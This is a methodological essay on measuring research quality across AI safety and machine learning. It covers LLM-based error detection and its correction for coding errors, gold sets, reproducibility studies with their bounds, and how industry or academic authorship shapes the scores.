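Language models can look for errors that a search for phrases can't detect, such as a mistake in a proof. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty calculations and tables that contradict the text. The model first listed possible mistakes. In a second pass, it removed those it classified as false alarms and marked any that might affect a paper's results or their interpretation. The check cost less than $0.50 per paper.

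The team ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers: 1,600 from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). The model flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

Members of the team checked all 316 of the model's flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, which is different from specificity. To measure sensitivity, which the study calls recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The model found 60% of them on average, from 54% of the wrong cross-references to 67% of the mathematical mistakes.

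These figures give a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes per paper:

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 = 6.5

The estimate is rough because both error rates come from unusual papers. All 60 papers in the precision test had at least one flag marked as potentially serious, so precision may differ in the other papers. Planted mistakes may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Seriousness was even harder to judge. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the model marked 76 as potentially serious and the human reviewers marked 86, but only 62 mistakes were on both lists (kappa = 0.66).

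#### Why TMLR's higher count doesn't mean less care

TMLR papers averaged 5.28 flags, compared with 4.68 at NeurIPS and 4.49 at ICLR. Part of the difference arises because the ICLR sample goes back to 2018, when counts were lower, while TMLR only started in 2022. In 2025 alone, NeurIPS had the highest average at 5.9, followed by TMLR at 5.5 and ICLR at 5.2. The 2025 difference between NeurIPS and TMLR could easily be chance, since the sample has only about 100 papers from each.

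The amount of mathematics matters too, because 54% of all flags concerned mathematics. Suppose papers at two venues get one flag for every ten formulas. If papers average 50 formulas at one venue and 40 at the other, they will average five flags and four, although the authors are equally careful. Some flags on formulas are also false. In one case, the software that converted a PDF to text dropped a square root, and the model reported the correct formula as a mistake. In another, the model flagged an unusual but properly defined symbol. Bianchi and colleagues don't report precision or recall by venue, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between venues is real.

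A longer paper also has more text that can be flagged. NeurIPS began requiring authors to include appendices in the main file in 2024, which could have made its later papers look worse, so the team repeated the NeurIPS check on only the first ten pages of each paper. The average number of flags still rose over time, so appendices don't explain the whole increase. But this check covered only NeurIPS, and it didn't limit the amount of mathematics on those pages.

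The same problems would arise if a team ran this check on AI safety and mainstream machine learning. A red-teaming paper with hardly any formulas might get two flags while a learning theory paper gets eight, even if the red-teaming paper drew conclusions far beyond its evidence. The model had instructions to ignore experimental design, so it wouldn't report that fault. The team could compare papers of similar length and type, and report mathematical flags separately, but it would still be measuring only one kind of care.

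The model's background knowledge may also bias its coding. The model flagged one paper for overstating the size of a dataset a hundredfold. It had no search tool, so it must have learned the correct size in training. It is more likely to catch such errors in papers that use well-known datasets than in papers that use newly collected data.

### How coding errors distort a comparison

For yes-or-no items, a short formula shows what coding errors do to a result. Suppose that a share p of papers follow a practice. The coder correctly marks some of these, and their number depends on the sensitivity. The coder also wrongly marks some of the remaining papers, a share of 1 − specificity. Adding the two groups gives

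observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first two rows of the table show a real gap between fields, coded with the same error rates in both. The last two rows show no real gap, but the two fields are coded with different sensitivities.

| | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap, field A | 60% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 52% |
| Real gap, field B | 40% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 38% |
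| No gap, field A | 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| No gap, field B | 50% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 37.5% |

Equal error rates multiply the gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. The direction of the difference stays the same as long as the coder does better than chance. Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they create a gap, 12.5 points here, between fields that don't differ. Software that recognizes only one field's terms could cause this, as could human coders.

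Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the field with an observed rate of 37.5%, the formula gives (0.375 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.325 / 0.65, or 50%. For the other field, it gives 0.45 / 0.90, also 50%, which removes the false gap between them.

The correction works only with the right error rates for each field. If the team used the average sensitivity of 0.825 for both fields, it would get 58% and 42%, and the false gap would grow from 12.5 points to 16. Using one set of error rates for two fields can therefore be worse than not correcting at all. Misreading a published error rate can be worse still. Correcting the 11% figure for COVID-19 research with the labels as printed would give an estimate that about −47% of articles share data.

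Coding rare practices requires especially high specificity. If no paper in either field cites an independent replication, a coder with 95% specificity will still report replications in 5% of papers. If specificity is 99% in one field and 95% in the other, replications will appear five times as common in the second.

### Correction in the Frontier Lag audit

Gringras and Salahshoor used this kind of correction in their audit of research on language models. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash screened 112,303 records and kept 18,574 papers. It then coded several items from their titles and abstracts, including whether a paper's conclusion was about AI in general or only about the models tested.

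The model coded about 42% of the conclusions as general. The audit compared the model's codes with a gold set, 231 papers whose correct codes two human coders had carefully settled. On this item, the model had a sensitivity of about 0.75 and a specificity of about 0.95, meaning that it missed about a quarter of the general conclusions and rarely coded other conclusions as general. Correcting for these errors raised the share to 52.5%, with a margin of error from 47.3% to 57.9%.

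The audit reached this figure by replacing each of the model's codes with the probability, estimated from the gold set, that the conclusion was really general. The formula gives nearly the same answer, (0.42 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 53%.

A team comparing two fields should check whether the software's error rates differ between them, as the audit did for two time periods. In the gold set, the share of general conclusions was 42% in papers from 2022–2024 and 60% in papers from 2025–2026. The software's error rates were almost identical in the two periods, so better detection in newer papers can't explain the rise.

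In one part of the audit, the gold set had too few papers for that. More than a third of the audited papers fell outside the five main subject areas, but only two papers in the gold set did. The overall estimate of 52.5% assumes that the model makes the same errors on these papers as on the others. If the model's results for these papers were left uncorrected, the estimate would be 48.5%.

Its margin of error also leaves out some of the software's inconsistency. In a test on 151 papers, two runs with the same instructions gave the same code only 88.7% of the time. The software's stated confidence didn't help identify the papers where the code changed, since it averaged about 0.95 on those papers and 0.97 overall.

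### Building and using gold sets

A team comparing AI safety with machine learning needs a gold set for each field. It should draw the papers at random from the sample the software will code, and have people from both fields code them without seeing the software's answers. As with the rubric's pilot, the team should use papers outside the gold sets to adjust its instructions to the software.

The gold set needs to include papers that the software did not flag. *Workflow for detecting biomedical articles with underlying open and restricted-access datasets* had mostly hand-checked articles in which its software found open data, which showed how many flags were wrong but not how many datasets the software had missed. It therefore checked another 100 unflagged articles and found one that the software should have caught. With a sample this small, the true share of unflagged articles that should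 have been caught could be as high as about 5%, which matters if only a tenth of all articles share data.

Gringras and Salahshoor's gold set has a similar limit. They drew it from papers that software had already classed as relevant, so it can't show how many relevant papers the software rejected. The conference tracker gives no error rate for the language model that sorted its papers. Estimating one would require a gold set with papers from both sides of the model's classification boundary.

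#### Errors by format

Error rates can vary with file format as well as with field. Bianchi and colleagues chose venues with single-column papers partly because software converts these to text more reliably. If the safety sample is mostly web pages and the machine learning sample is mostly PDFs, conversion errors will look like a difference between the fields. The team should calculate error rates separately for each format. It can also run the software on both versions of papers that exist as a web page and a PDF. Any difference in the codes between versions must come from the format or from changes to the text.

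#### Corrected rates and their margins

The software's rates are simple to correct if a random sample of papers from each field has been checked by hand. *Assessment of transparency indicators in space medicine* checked 200 papers by hand and used the results to correct the rates for its own field. It multiplied the share of papers the software flagged by the proportion of them that really have the practice, did the same for the unflagged papers, and added the two results.

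For example, take the field in which the software's sensitivity was 0.70. The team runs the software on 2,000 papers and flags 37.5% of them. It also codes 200 of them by hand. The software flagged 75 of these, of which 70 really follow the practice, and left 125 unflagged, of which 30 do. The corrected rate is

0.375 × 70/75 + 0.625 × 30/125 = 50%

The margin of error is about 5.3 points either way. Without the correction, it would have seemed to be only 2.1 points, but centered on the wrong answer. If the team had used only its 200 hand-coded papers, the margin would have been 6.9 points. The team would have had to code about 336 papers by hand to reach 5.3 points, so the software saves coding 136 papers in this example.

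Running the software on 20,000 papers instead of 2,000 would reduce the margin only to 5.2 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small gold set. Doubling the gold set to 400 would reduce it to 3.9. A more accurate coder also reduces the margin. In the other field, where sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the same number of papers gives a margin of 3.6 points. The corrected gap between the fields is zero, with a margin of about 6.4 points.

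The team can't use the proportion of correct flags from another field, even if the software is equally accurate there, because that proportion depends on how common the practice is. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, 92% of flags are right when 60% of papers follow the practice, but only 84% are right when 40% do.

### Checking with a second model

Coding the same papers with a second language model, preferably from a different developer, can show whether the result depends on the choice of coder. Gringras and Salahshoor compared how three models coded their item on general conclusions in 150 papers. Kappa was 0.71 between DeepSeek V4 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 0.67 between Claude and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.53 between DeepSeek and Gemini. If safety papers lead by ten points with one model's codes but show no difference with another's, the team should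 publish both results and examine the papers that the models coded differently.

Papers chosen because coders disagreed on them can't replace the random gold set, since they are unusually hard to code. Agreement between language models can't replace it either. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that language models may share weaknesses, so two of them can make the same mistake on the same paper.

#### How newer models perform

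The audit also tested models from 2026 against its gold set. The table shows kappa between each model's codes and the settled human ones:

| Item | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper compares the model with people | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Whether the conclusion is favourable | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Whether the conclusion is about AI in general | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
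| Main model tested | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

On the first three items, Claude agreed with the gold set about as well as the two human coders had agreed with each other. This comparison may make the models look somewhat better than they are, because a language model had helped settle the human coders' disagreements. No model was best on every item, and how well a model did on one item did not reliably predict how well it did on another. For example, GPT-5.4 mini was second best at recognising comparisons with people but far behind the others at recognising general conclusions.

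Gringras and Salahshoor also cite two medical studies from 2026. In one, by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 0.911 and a specificity of 0.921 when deciding which papers belonged in a review. In the other, by Ko and colleagues, the older models GPT-4o and o1 were right 86% to 100% of the time on factual questions about what 159 papers reported. These results are encouraging for items about a paper's type or what it states, but they are weaker evidence that a model can judge whether an experiment suits its claim, which human coders often disagree about.

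Developers replace their models every few months, so published error rates soon apply only to old models. The team should record the exact version it uses and measure that version's errors on its own gold sets. Gringras and Salahshoor registered a plan to use GPT-5.4 mini but switched to DeepSeek for the whole audit, partly because DeepSeek cost about 7% as much per token, the unit of text that developers charge for. Switching is reasonable if the team recodes both fields with the new model. If it codes the machine learning papers with one model and the safety papers with its successor, a difference between the models can be mistaken for a difference between the fields.

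## Re-running published work

Someone has to reproduce a published result to find out whether it holds, but for many papers, nobody outside the original team has the material to do so.

### Three ways to produce a result again

A replicator can run the original code on the original data, rebuild the method from the paper's description, or repeat the study with new data. Researchers use "reproduction" and "replication" loosely for all three, so anyone comparing fields should say which one they mean.

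| Check | What success suggests | What failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Running the authors' code on their data | The paper reports the results accurately | Files are missing, software has changed, or the paper contains a mistake |
| Rebuilding the method from the paper | The description is complete, and the result doesn't depend on a quirk of the original code | The paper omits a detail, or the replicator made a mistake |
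| Repeating the study with new data | The result was probably not a fluke | The first result was luck, the second study missed a real effect, or the studies differ in a way that matters |

Careless work can pass any of these checks. For example, if a model's training data included the test questions, anyone who re-runs the code will get the same misleadingly high score. Repeating a study with new data protects against more errors, but not against a design fault that both studies share.

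### Results from the social sciences

The largest recent body of evidence comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), covers re-analysis of the same data. The team randomly chose 600 papers from 62 journals, each with a statistically significant claim in its abstract. Only 144 papers had data available, and the team obtained source data for another 38. Analysts assessed 143 of these 182 papers. They reproduced the published figures exactly for 53.6% and at least roughly, usually within 15%, for 73.5%.

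The accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones, reports that analysts got at least roughly the same result for 88% of papers when they had both data and code, 73% when they had only the data, and 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from its sources. These differences don't prove that authors who share less are less careful, because having less material also made the analysts' job harder.

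*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of published findings with new data. Teams started work on 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. They chose papers partly by cost and expertise, so psychology's share rose from 25% of the eligible papers to 35% of the completed ones. The replications found a significant effect in the original direction for 49.3% of papers, although most of the new studies were large enough to be almost certain to detect an effect of the original size.

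The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Some decline was likely, because the project selected only positive results and luck had probably inflated some of them.

The two studies give different pictures of the disciplines. Papers with several claims can count as partly successful, hence the fractions:

| Discipline | Authors provided data | Same data: at least roughly the same result | New data: significant effect in the same direction |
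|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 46 of 85 (54%) | 34.7 of 41.9 (83%) | 7.8 of 15 (52%) |
| Economics | 40 of 102 (39%) | 23.9 of 33.0 (72%) | 10.2 of 24 (43%) |
| Business, education, psychology and sociology | 60 of 413 (15%) | 45.8 of 70.0 (65%) | 62.8 of 125 (50%) |

Economists shared data far more often than researchers in the four combined disciplines, but their findings replicated no more often in new data. Education had the highest replication rate, 63%, but that comes from only 13 papers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 83%. Chance could easily produce differences in replication as large as those between the six disciplines (p = 0.76).

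The differences in sharing may come partly from journals' rules. In 2018, 78% of the economics and political science journals required data or code sharing, or checked results themselves, compared with 7% of the other journals. Data sharing is therefore good evidence of a discipline's norms but a poor guide to whether its findings will replicate.

### Re-running machine learning papers

Machine learning experiments are easier to repeat than surveys or school trials because they consist largely of code, but authors often release too little of it. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used a language model to inspect 100 randomly chosen empirical papers. Authors had released code for 87 of them, but there were only eight papers for which the model found the code behind every result it traced.

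In 2026, several teams used AI agents to do the re-running. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, each with one result to reproduce and a computing budget. They grouped the papers by what the authors had released:

| Released by the authors | Share of 687 papers checked | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 33% | 14 of 34 (41%) |
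| Code and data, but no trained model | 44% | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| No code | 13% | 5 of 33 (15%) |

The remaining 10% of papers had no experiments or depended on material that the team couldn't get.

These low rates are mostly evidence about the agents. Salunkhe and colleagues had verified that everything needed to re-run the first group of papers was available, yet the best agent still failed on 20 of the 34. Failed attempts stopped after using, on average, only 29% of their computing budget. The team also didn't test the strongest models of 2026.

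A human replicator did much better some years earlier. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, Raff describes trying to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeding with 162, or 64%. The papers, the replicators and the tests of success were all different, so the gap between 64% and 15% doesn't show that papers have become less reliable.

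#### When a failed run isn't the authors' fault

Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, checked all 36 papers at the STAI-X conference before publication. Authors first filled in a checklist describing how to produce each table and figure and what might prevent it. Agents then spent up to 30 minutes on each of the 133 results, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise with the authors.

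The agents got no output for 85 results. In 68 of these cases (80%), they judged that the authors had nothing to fix, for instance because the full experiment would take too long or the authors had disclosed that some data were private. Three of the 48 successful runs produced output that was incomplete or didn't match the paper. Counting only failed runs as faults would therefore have included 68 results that the agents didn't consider faulty and missed these three.

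Reviewers raised 20 problems in ten papers. Fourteen were cases of missing code, nine of them in one paper. Every problem was eventually closed, but some were closed only because the authors had supplied the missing code, and nobody then ran that code in full. In one case, an agent reported code as missing, but a reviewer found it elsewhere in the authors' files.

The authors' explanations also influenced the verdicts. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of those ten papers, agents asked for corrections or clarification in 58% of assessments with the completed checklists and 72% with blank ones. Some of the extra requests probably came from misunderstandings that an explanation would have prevented. But one agent with a blank checklist noticed that the code and the paper used different thresholds, which the agents following the authors' instructions had missed. If authors in one field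 write fuller explanations, the field may appear to have fewer faults, so a team should run the audit both with and without the explanations.

#### The open reproductions of ICML papers

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* was a much larger effort with looser controls. It invited volunteers to use coding agents to test the main claims of every paper at the conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%.

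The volunteers found some real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness. They also made mistakes. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers withdrew one finding against a paper because the volunteers had compared runtimes in different units. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

Some of the checks didn't test the claim. One paper stated that its dataset contained 111,179 queries. A volunteer's report, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, called this "directionally consistent" with the results of running a language model on five unrelated maths problems. Another report, *Falsification logbook*, examined six claims in a paper on reasoning and rejected them all by doing arithmetic on the paper's own tables, without running any model. Such arithmetic can reveal inconsistencies, but it is closer to finding errors by reading than to repeating an experiment.

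#### Small copies of large experiments

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Faraday that was trained to recreate figures from well-known papers. The team removed a figure from each paper and gave the agent an hour, internet access and a seventh of a powerful graphics processor. If the original experiment was too large, the agent had to design a faithful smaller version. Faraday outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from scientific papers unlike those in its training.

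A language model judged each attempt on five criteria, including how closely the new figure resembled the original and whether the experiment tested the paper's claim. These scores measure the quality of the attempt. A failure doesn't show that the original work was wrong, because an effect that appears in a large model may be absent from a small one, or an hour may be too short. Faraday's average score in a field therefore doesn't measure the share of that field's results that are true.

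### What can distort a comparison of success rates

#### Different tests of success

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success to their replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest came from a method that pools the original data with the new data, so the original result counts as evidence for itself. Methods that require the two effects to be about the same size gave some of the lowest rates, partly because they also count a larger effect in the replication as a failure. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication often provide too little information to judge success reliably with any of these methods.

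Using the same rule in both fields helps, but the rule may be easier to satisfy in one of them. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had five people run each experiment and counted a published score as reproduced if it fell within about three standard deviations of their average score. If the five scores average 84% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the published score must be between 82.5% and 85.5%. With a standard deviation of 3 points, anything from 75% to 93% passes. A field with noisier experiments could therefore have a higher success rate, so the team comparing the fields should report how wide the ranges were.

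The denominator matters too. Wang and colleagues tested 1,463 results from 36 ICML papers:

| Outcome | Share of results |
|---|---|
| Matched the published score | 70.3% |
| Ran but didn't match | 12.5% |
| Didn't run, because of missing files or faulty code, for example | 12.7% |
| Needed too much computing power or restricted access | 4.4% |

The success rate is 70% if it counts all the results, but 85% if it counts only those that ran. If one field's study used the first figure and the other's used the second, the fields would seem to differ by 15 points even if their results were the same.

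The success rate also rises when a paper or claim gets several chances to succeed. The ICML volunteers examined about 16 claims per paper. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of verification, 56% of papers would have at least one verified claim. Similarly, when several teams had re-analysed one claim, Miske and colleagues chose between their results by rules that favoured success. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, counting the best of three would give a 94% success rate.

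#### Easy claims

Replicators usually prefer claims that take few resources to test. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the experiment that needed the least computing time while still supporting the central claim. This is sensible, but it may leave the headline result untested. The ICML volunteers chose which papers to re-run.

Suppose that in both fields, 80% of cheap experiments and 40% of expensive ones succeed when re-run. If four in five of the re-run experiments are cheap in one field, but only one in five in the other, the fields' success rates will be 72% and 48%. To avoid this distortion, the team should select claims by the same rule in both fields, before anyone checks how easy they are to test, and compare experiments of similar cost.

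#### The replicator's skill

Wang and colleagues also tested four agents on results that people had already reproduced. Working from the original files, the agents reproduced 76.4% of them on average, and the best agent beat the worst by 21.6 percentage points. Giving the machine learning papers to one agent and the safety papers to another could therefore create a large false difference between the fields. When the agents received repaired code and clear instructions, the average rose to 92.6% and the gap shrank to 3.9 points.

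Even a single agent may be better at reproducing work in one field than in the other, perhaps because its training included more of that field's code. The team can measure this by having the agent reproduce results from both fields that experts have already reproduced. It can then correct for any difference as it would for unequal sensitivity in automated coding.

### Bounds for papers that nobody could re-run

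A success rate covers only the papers that someone tried to re-run, and these are rarely typical. Wang and colleagues started with 742 highly rated ICML papers, found 241 that had code and weren't purely theoretical, drew 50 of those at random and kept 36. Four of the 14 they dropped needed access to a closed model. Salunkhe and colleagues also excluded papers that relied on paid access to a company's model. In AI safety, the same rules would probably exclude a lot of red-teaming research on commercial systems.

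Without any assumptions about the missing papers, a team can still calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates for a whole field. The lowest assumes that every unattempted paper would fail, and the highest that every one would succeed. If a is the share of papers attempted and s is the success rate among them:

lowest rate = a × s

highest rate = a × s + (1 − a)

In an invented example, replicators succeed with 70% of the papers they attempt in both fields, but can attempt twice as many in the second:

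| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers attempted | 30% | 60% |
| Success among those attempted | 70% | 70% |
| Lowest rate for all papers | 21% | 42% |
| Highest rate for all papers | 91% | 82% |

Field A could be up to 49 points better than field B or up to 61 points worse, so we can learn almost nothing from the equal success rates about which field is more reliable.

The real figures are just as inconclusive. In the SCORE results, the bounds for re-analysis of the same data are about 41% and 92% for political science, 23% and 91% for economics, and 11% and 94% for the other four disciplines together. For new data, the bounds across all 1,500 eligible papers are 5% and 94%.

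#### Narrowing the bounds

The distance between the bounds equals the share of papers that nobody attempted. Researchers can reduce it by obtaining more of the missing material, for example by asking authors for files, paying for computing time or analysing private data under a confidentiality agreement. A larger sample doesn't reduce it if the same share of papers still can't be attempted.

Doing this for every paper would be expensive, but the team can do it for a random sample of the missing ones. Suppose that it picks 50 of the unattempted papers in field A and, with much more effort, manages to test 40, of which 20 succeed. Even if the last ten would all have failed or all have succeeded, the rate among these 50 papers must be between 40% and 60%. The bounds for the whole field become

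0.21 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 49%

0.21 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 63%

The gap between the bounds has narrowed from 70 points to 14, although with only 50 papers, chance could move each bound by about 10 points. Choosing the 50 most promising papers instead would bring back the original problem.

Assumptions can also narrow the bounds. If the missing papers would succeed no more often than the attempted ones, neither field's rate can be above 70%, which leaves 21% to 70% for field A and 42% to 70% for field B. The SCORE results make this assumption plausible, since success fell as analysts had less material. But authors may withhold data for reasons unrelated to quality, such as patients' privacy or a company's trade secrets, and those reasons may be more common in one field. The team should choose its assumptions before seeing the results and publish the wider bounds as well.

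For some purposes, the lower bound is the right figure to use. Miske and colleagues point out that if readers want to know what share of results outsiders can verify, papers without data belong in the denominator. The rate is then 17.5% instead of more than 70%. By the same measure, field B in the example scores 42% and field A scores 21%. This is a fair comparison of how open the two fields are to checking, though the unverified papers in field A may be sound.

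## Separating the field from who produced the work

A field may look closed to outside checks only because companies write many of its papers and keep their code private. If those companies are just as secretive when they publish in other fields, the field isn't the cause. Before crediting or blaming AI safety for a gap in scores, a team has to work out how much of the gap comes from who produced the papers. Most papers come from company labs, universities, or independent researchers and non-profits.

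### How producers differ

Industry labs have far more computing power than most universities. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that industry's share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A lab with enough computing power can run each experiment many times and report how much the results vary, which raises its score for analysis. A university group that has computing power for only one run loses those points, however careful its members are. It may do better by choosing a question that it can test properly with less computing power.

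Labs can also study models that nobody else can inspect. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a working paper from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out that only companies hold the logs of how people use their systems, the reports of safety incidents and the data used to adjust the models. Staff with this access can design better tests, but outsiders can't check them. Labs will therefore tend to do well on a rubric item about design, but will lose points on one about independent verification.

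Disclosure rules mostly lower the scores of company labs. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) write in *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* that companies withhold code for legal or security reasons or to slow down competitors. A common compromise is to release the trained model and the code for running it, but not the training code. A lab that does this ties with a university group that released everything if a rubric item gives a point for any code, but gets nothing if the item requires training code. Safety researchers sometimes have another reason for secrecy, because details of an attack can help attackers. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure to allow for such hazards and for commercial confidentiality. A rubric that gives credit for a documented reason to withhold code would narrow the score gap between company labs and universities.

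Incentives are harder to see in a paper. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) held ten interviews with representatives of AI model developers. One interviewee said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. Another said that companies leave out environmental costs to avoid looking bad. University researchers have no product to protect, but they need publications, which may tempt them to oversell a new method. Independent researchers may depend on very few funders. The conference tracker found 120 safety papers that credit Open Philanthropy, compared with ten for the next most credited philanthropic funder.

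Review before publication also varies. The non-profit research organisation RAND had independent reviewers assess *AI Security Priorities* (2026), told them about the authors' conflicts of interest, and asked whether the methods could have favoured those interests. Work that an independent researcher posts on a forum may have had no reviewer. Someone who codes papers only by whether a conference accepted them would put both kinds of work in the same category.

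### Evidence from AI research

#### Who writes safety papers

Who produced the work can distort a comparison only if the two fields have different mixes of producers. The SSRC study by Strauss and colleagues offers some evidence that they do. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from 2020 to early 2025, written at five companies and six American universities, and classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Companies account for 383 of those (33%) and 2,157 of the other 8,261 (26%). The study labels the second group "all generative AI", although the total reaches 9,439 only when the two groups are added together.

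The two fields differ modestly in their mix of company and university papers. If companies released code for 30% of their papers and universities for 75% in both fields, that difference would make safety's code-release rate about 3 percentage points lower. The study can't give the true mix for either field because it leaves out independent researchers and most universities.

The mix of who produced the work also depends heavily on the venue. In the conference tracker, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together appear on at most 232 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 10%. A sample that included company blogs would contain a much larger share of work from AI labs.

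Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models, while universities do most of the work on ethics and bias. Since worst-case reporting varied by topic in Navaie's pilot, a company's score for worst-case reporting could depend on what it studies. Their SSRC study measures topics and citations, so it can't show whether companies or universities work more carefully.

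#### Code and documentation

The largest comparison by affiliation appears to find no difference between academic and industry papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 52,328 empirical papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven items, including open code, open data and a description of the hardware. For each item, conference and year, it compared purely academic papers with papers that had at least one industry author. The academic papers were ahead in 177 of the 378 comparisons and the industry papers in 200, with one tie, a split consistent with chance.

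Two consistent patterns cancel out in that total. In the study's detailed results for 2022 to 2024, academic papers shared their code more often than industry papers at all five conferences in all three years. Industry papers more often explained how they had split their data for training and testing, also at every conference in every year, so each side gets 15 wins. The total also counts a one-point gap the same as a 30-point gap, so it can't show how large the differences are.

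Smaller studies also found less code sharing in industry research. Aitken and colleagues randomly chose 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a conference on language processing, and found public code or data for 94% of the academic papers and 75% of those with an industry author. The 19-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) found that in research on AI for healthcare, industry teams shared code slightly less often than academic or mixed teams.

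Missing code can make a study harder to reproduce. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues report that they fully or partly reproduced 86% of the highly cited AI studies that shared code and data, but only 33% of those that shared data alone. Both samples were small, with seven studies in the first group and 15 in the second.

Coakley and colleagues also found that academic papers led on most items until 2017 and industry papers led from 2018 onwards. The share of papers with industry authors has fallen from its peak between 2018 and 2021, and the researchers suggest that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic work. Companies can withhold commercially valuable research and publish work they don't mind sharing. If so, the improvement reflects which papers companies publish more than how carefully their staff work.

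#### Developers and outside evaluators

Reuel and colleagues found a much larger gap when they scored reports on the social impacts of AI models, such as bias and energy use. On a scale from 0 to 3 for detail, developers' reports on their own models averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

Much of this gap may come from the type of document. A developer's report scored 0 on any topic it skipped, but the team found outside evaluations by searching for work on each topic, so a study that ignored the topic would rarely have entered the sample. Among developers' reports at the time of release, universities scored only 0.21 points higher than companies. Individual companies differed far more, with averages in a sample of developers ranging from 0.29 for AI21 Labs and Z.ai to 1.30 for Google. Comparing safety and machine learning papers within the "company" group would therefore still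 mix up differences between fields with differences between labs if each field's papers came mostly from a different lab.

### What quality checks missed in medicine

Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, so medical researchers have studied for decades how a trial's funding affects its results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

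| Comparison of industry-sponsored studies with others | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results for the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

Sponsored studies favoured the product more often, but the standard quality items didn't explain why. Cochrane found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, how completely they followed them up or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A team that scored only these items would have rated the sponsored studies as equal or slightly better.

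Companies may simply test drugs they have good reason to expect will work. They can also compare a drug with a weak alternative, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, without losing a point on the checklist. Cochrane attributes the pattern to biases that standard tools miss. Sponsored studies did worse on only one item, the agreement between their conclusions and their results, and that finding rests on only six papers.

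Later evidence points the same way. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined industry-funded trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders. Publishing the full protocol made no clear difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials that published it and 84% of those that didn't.

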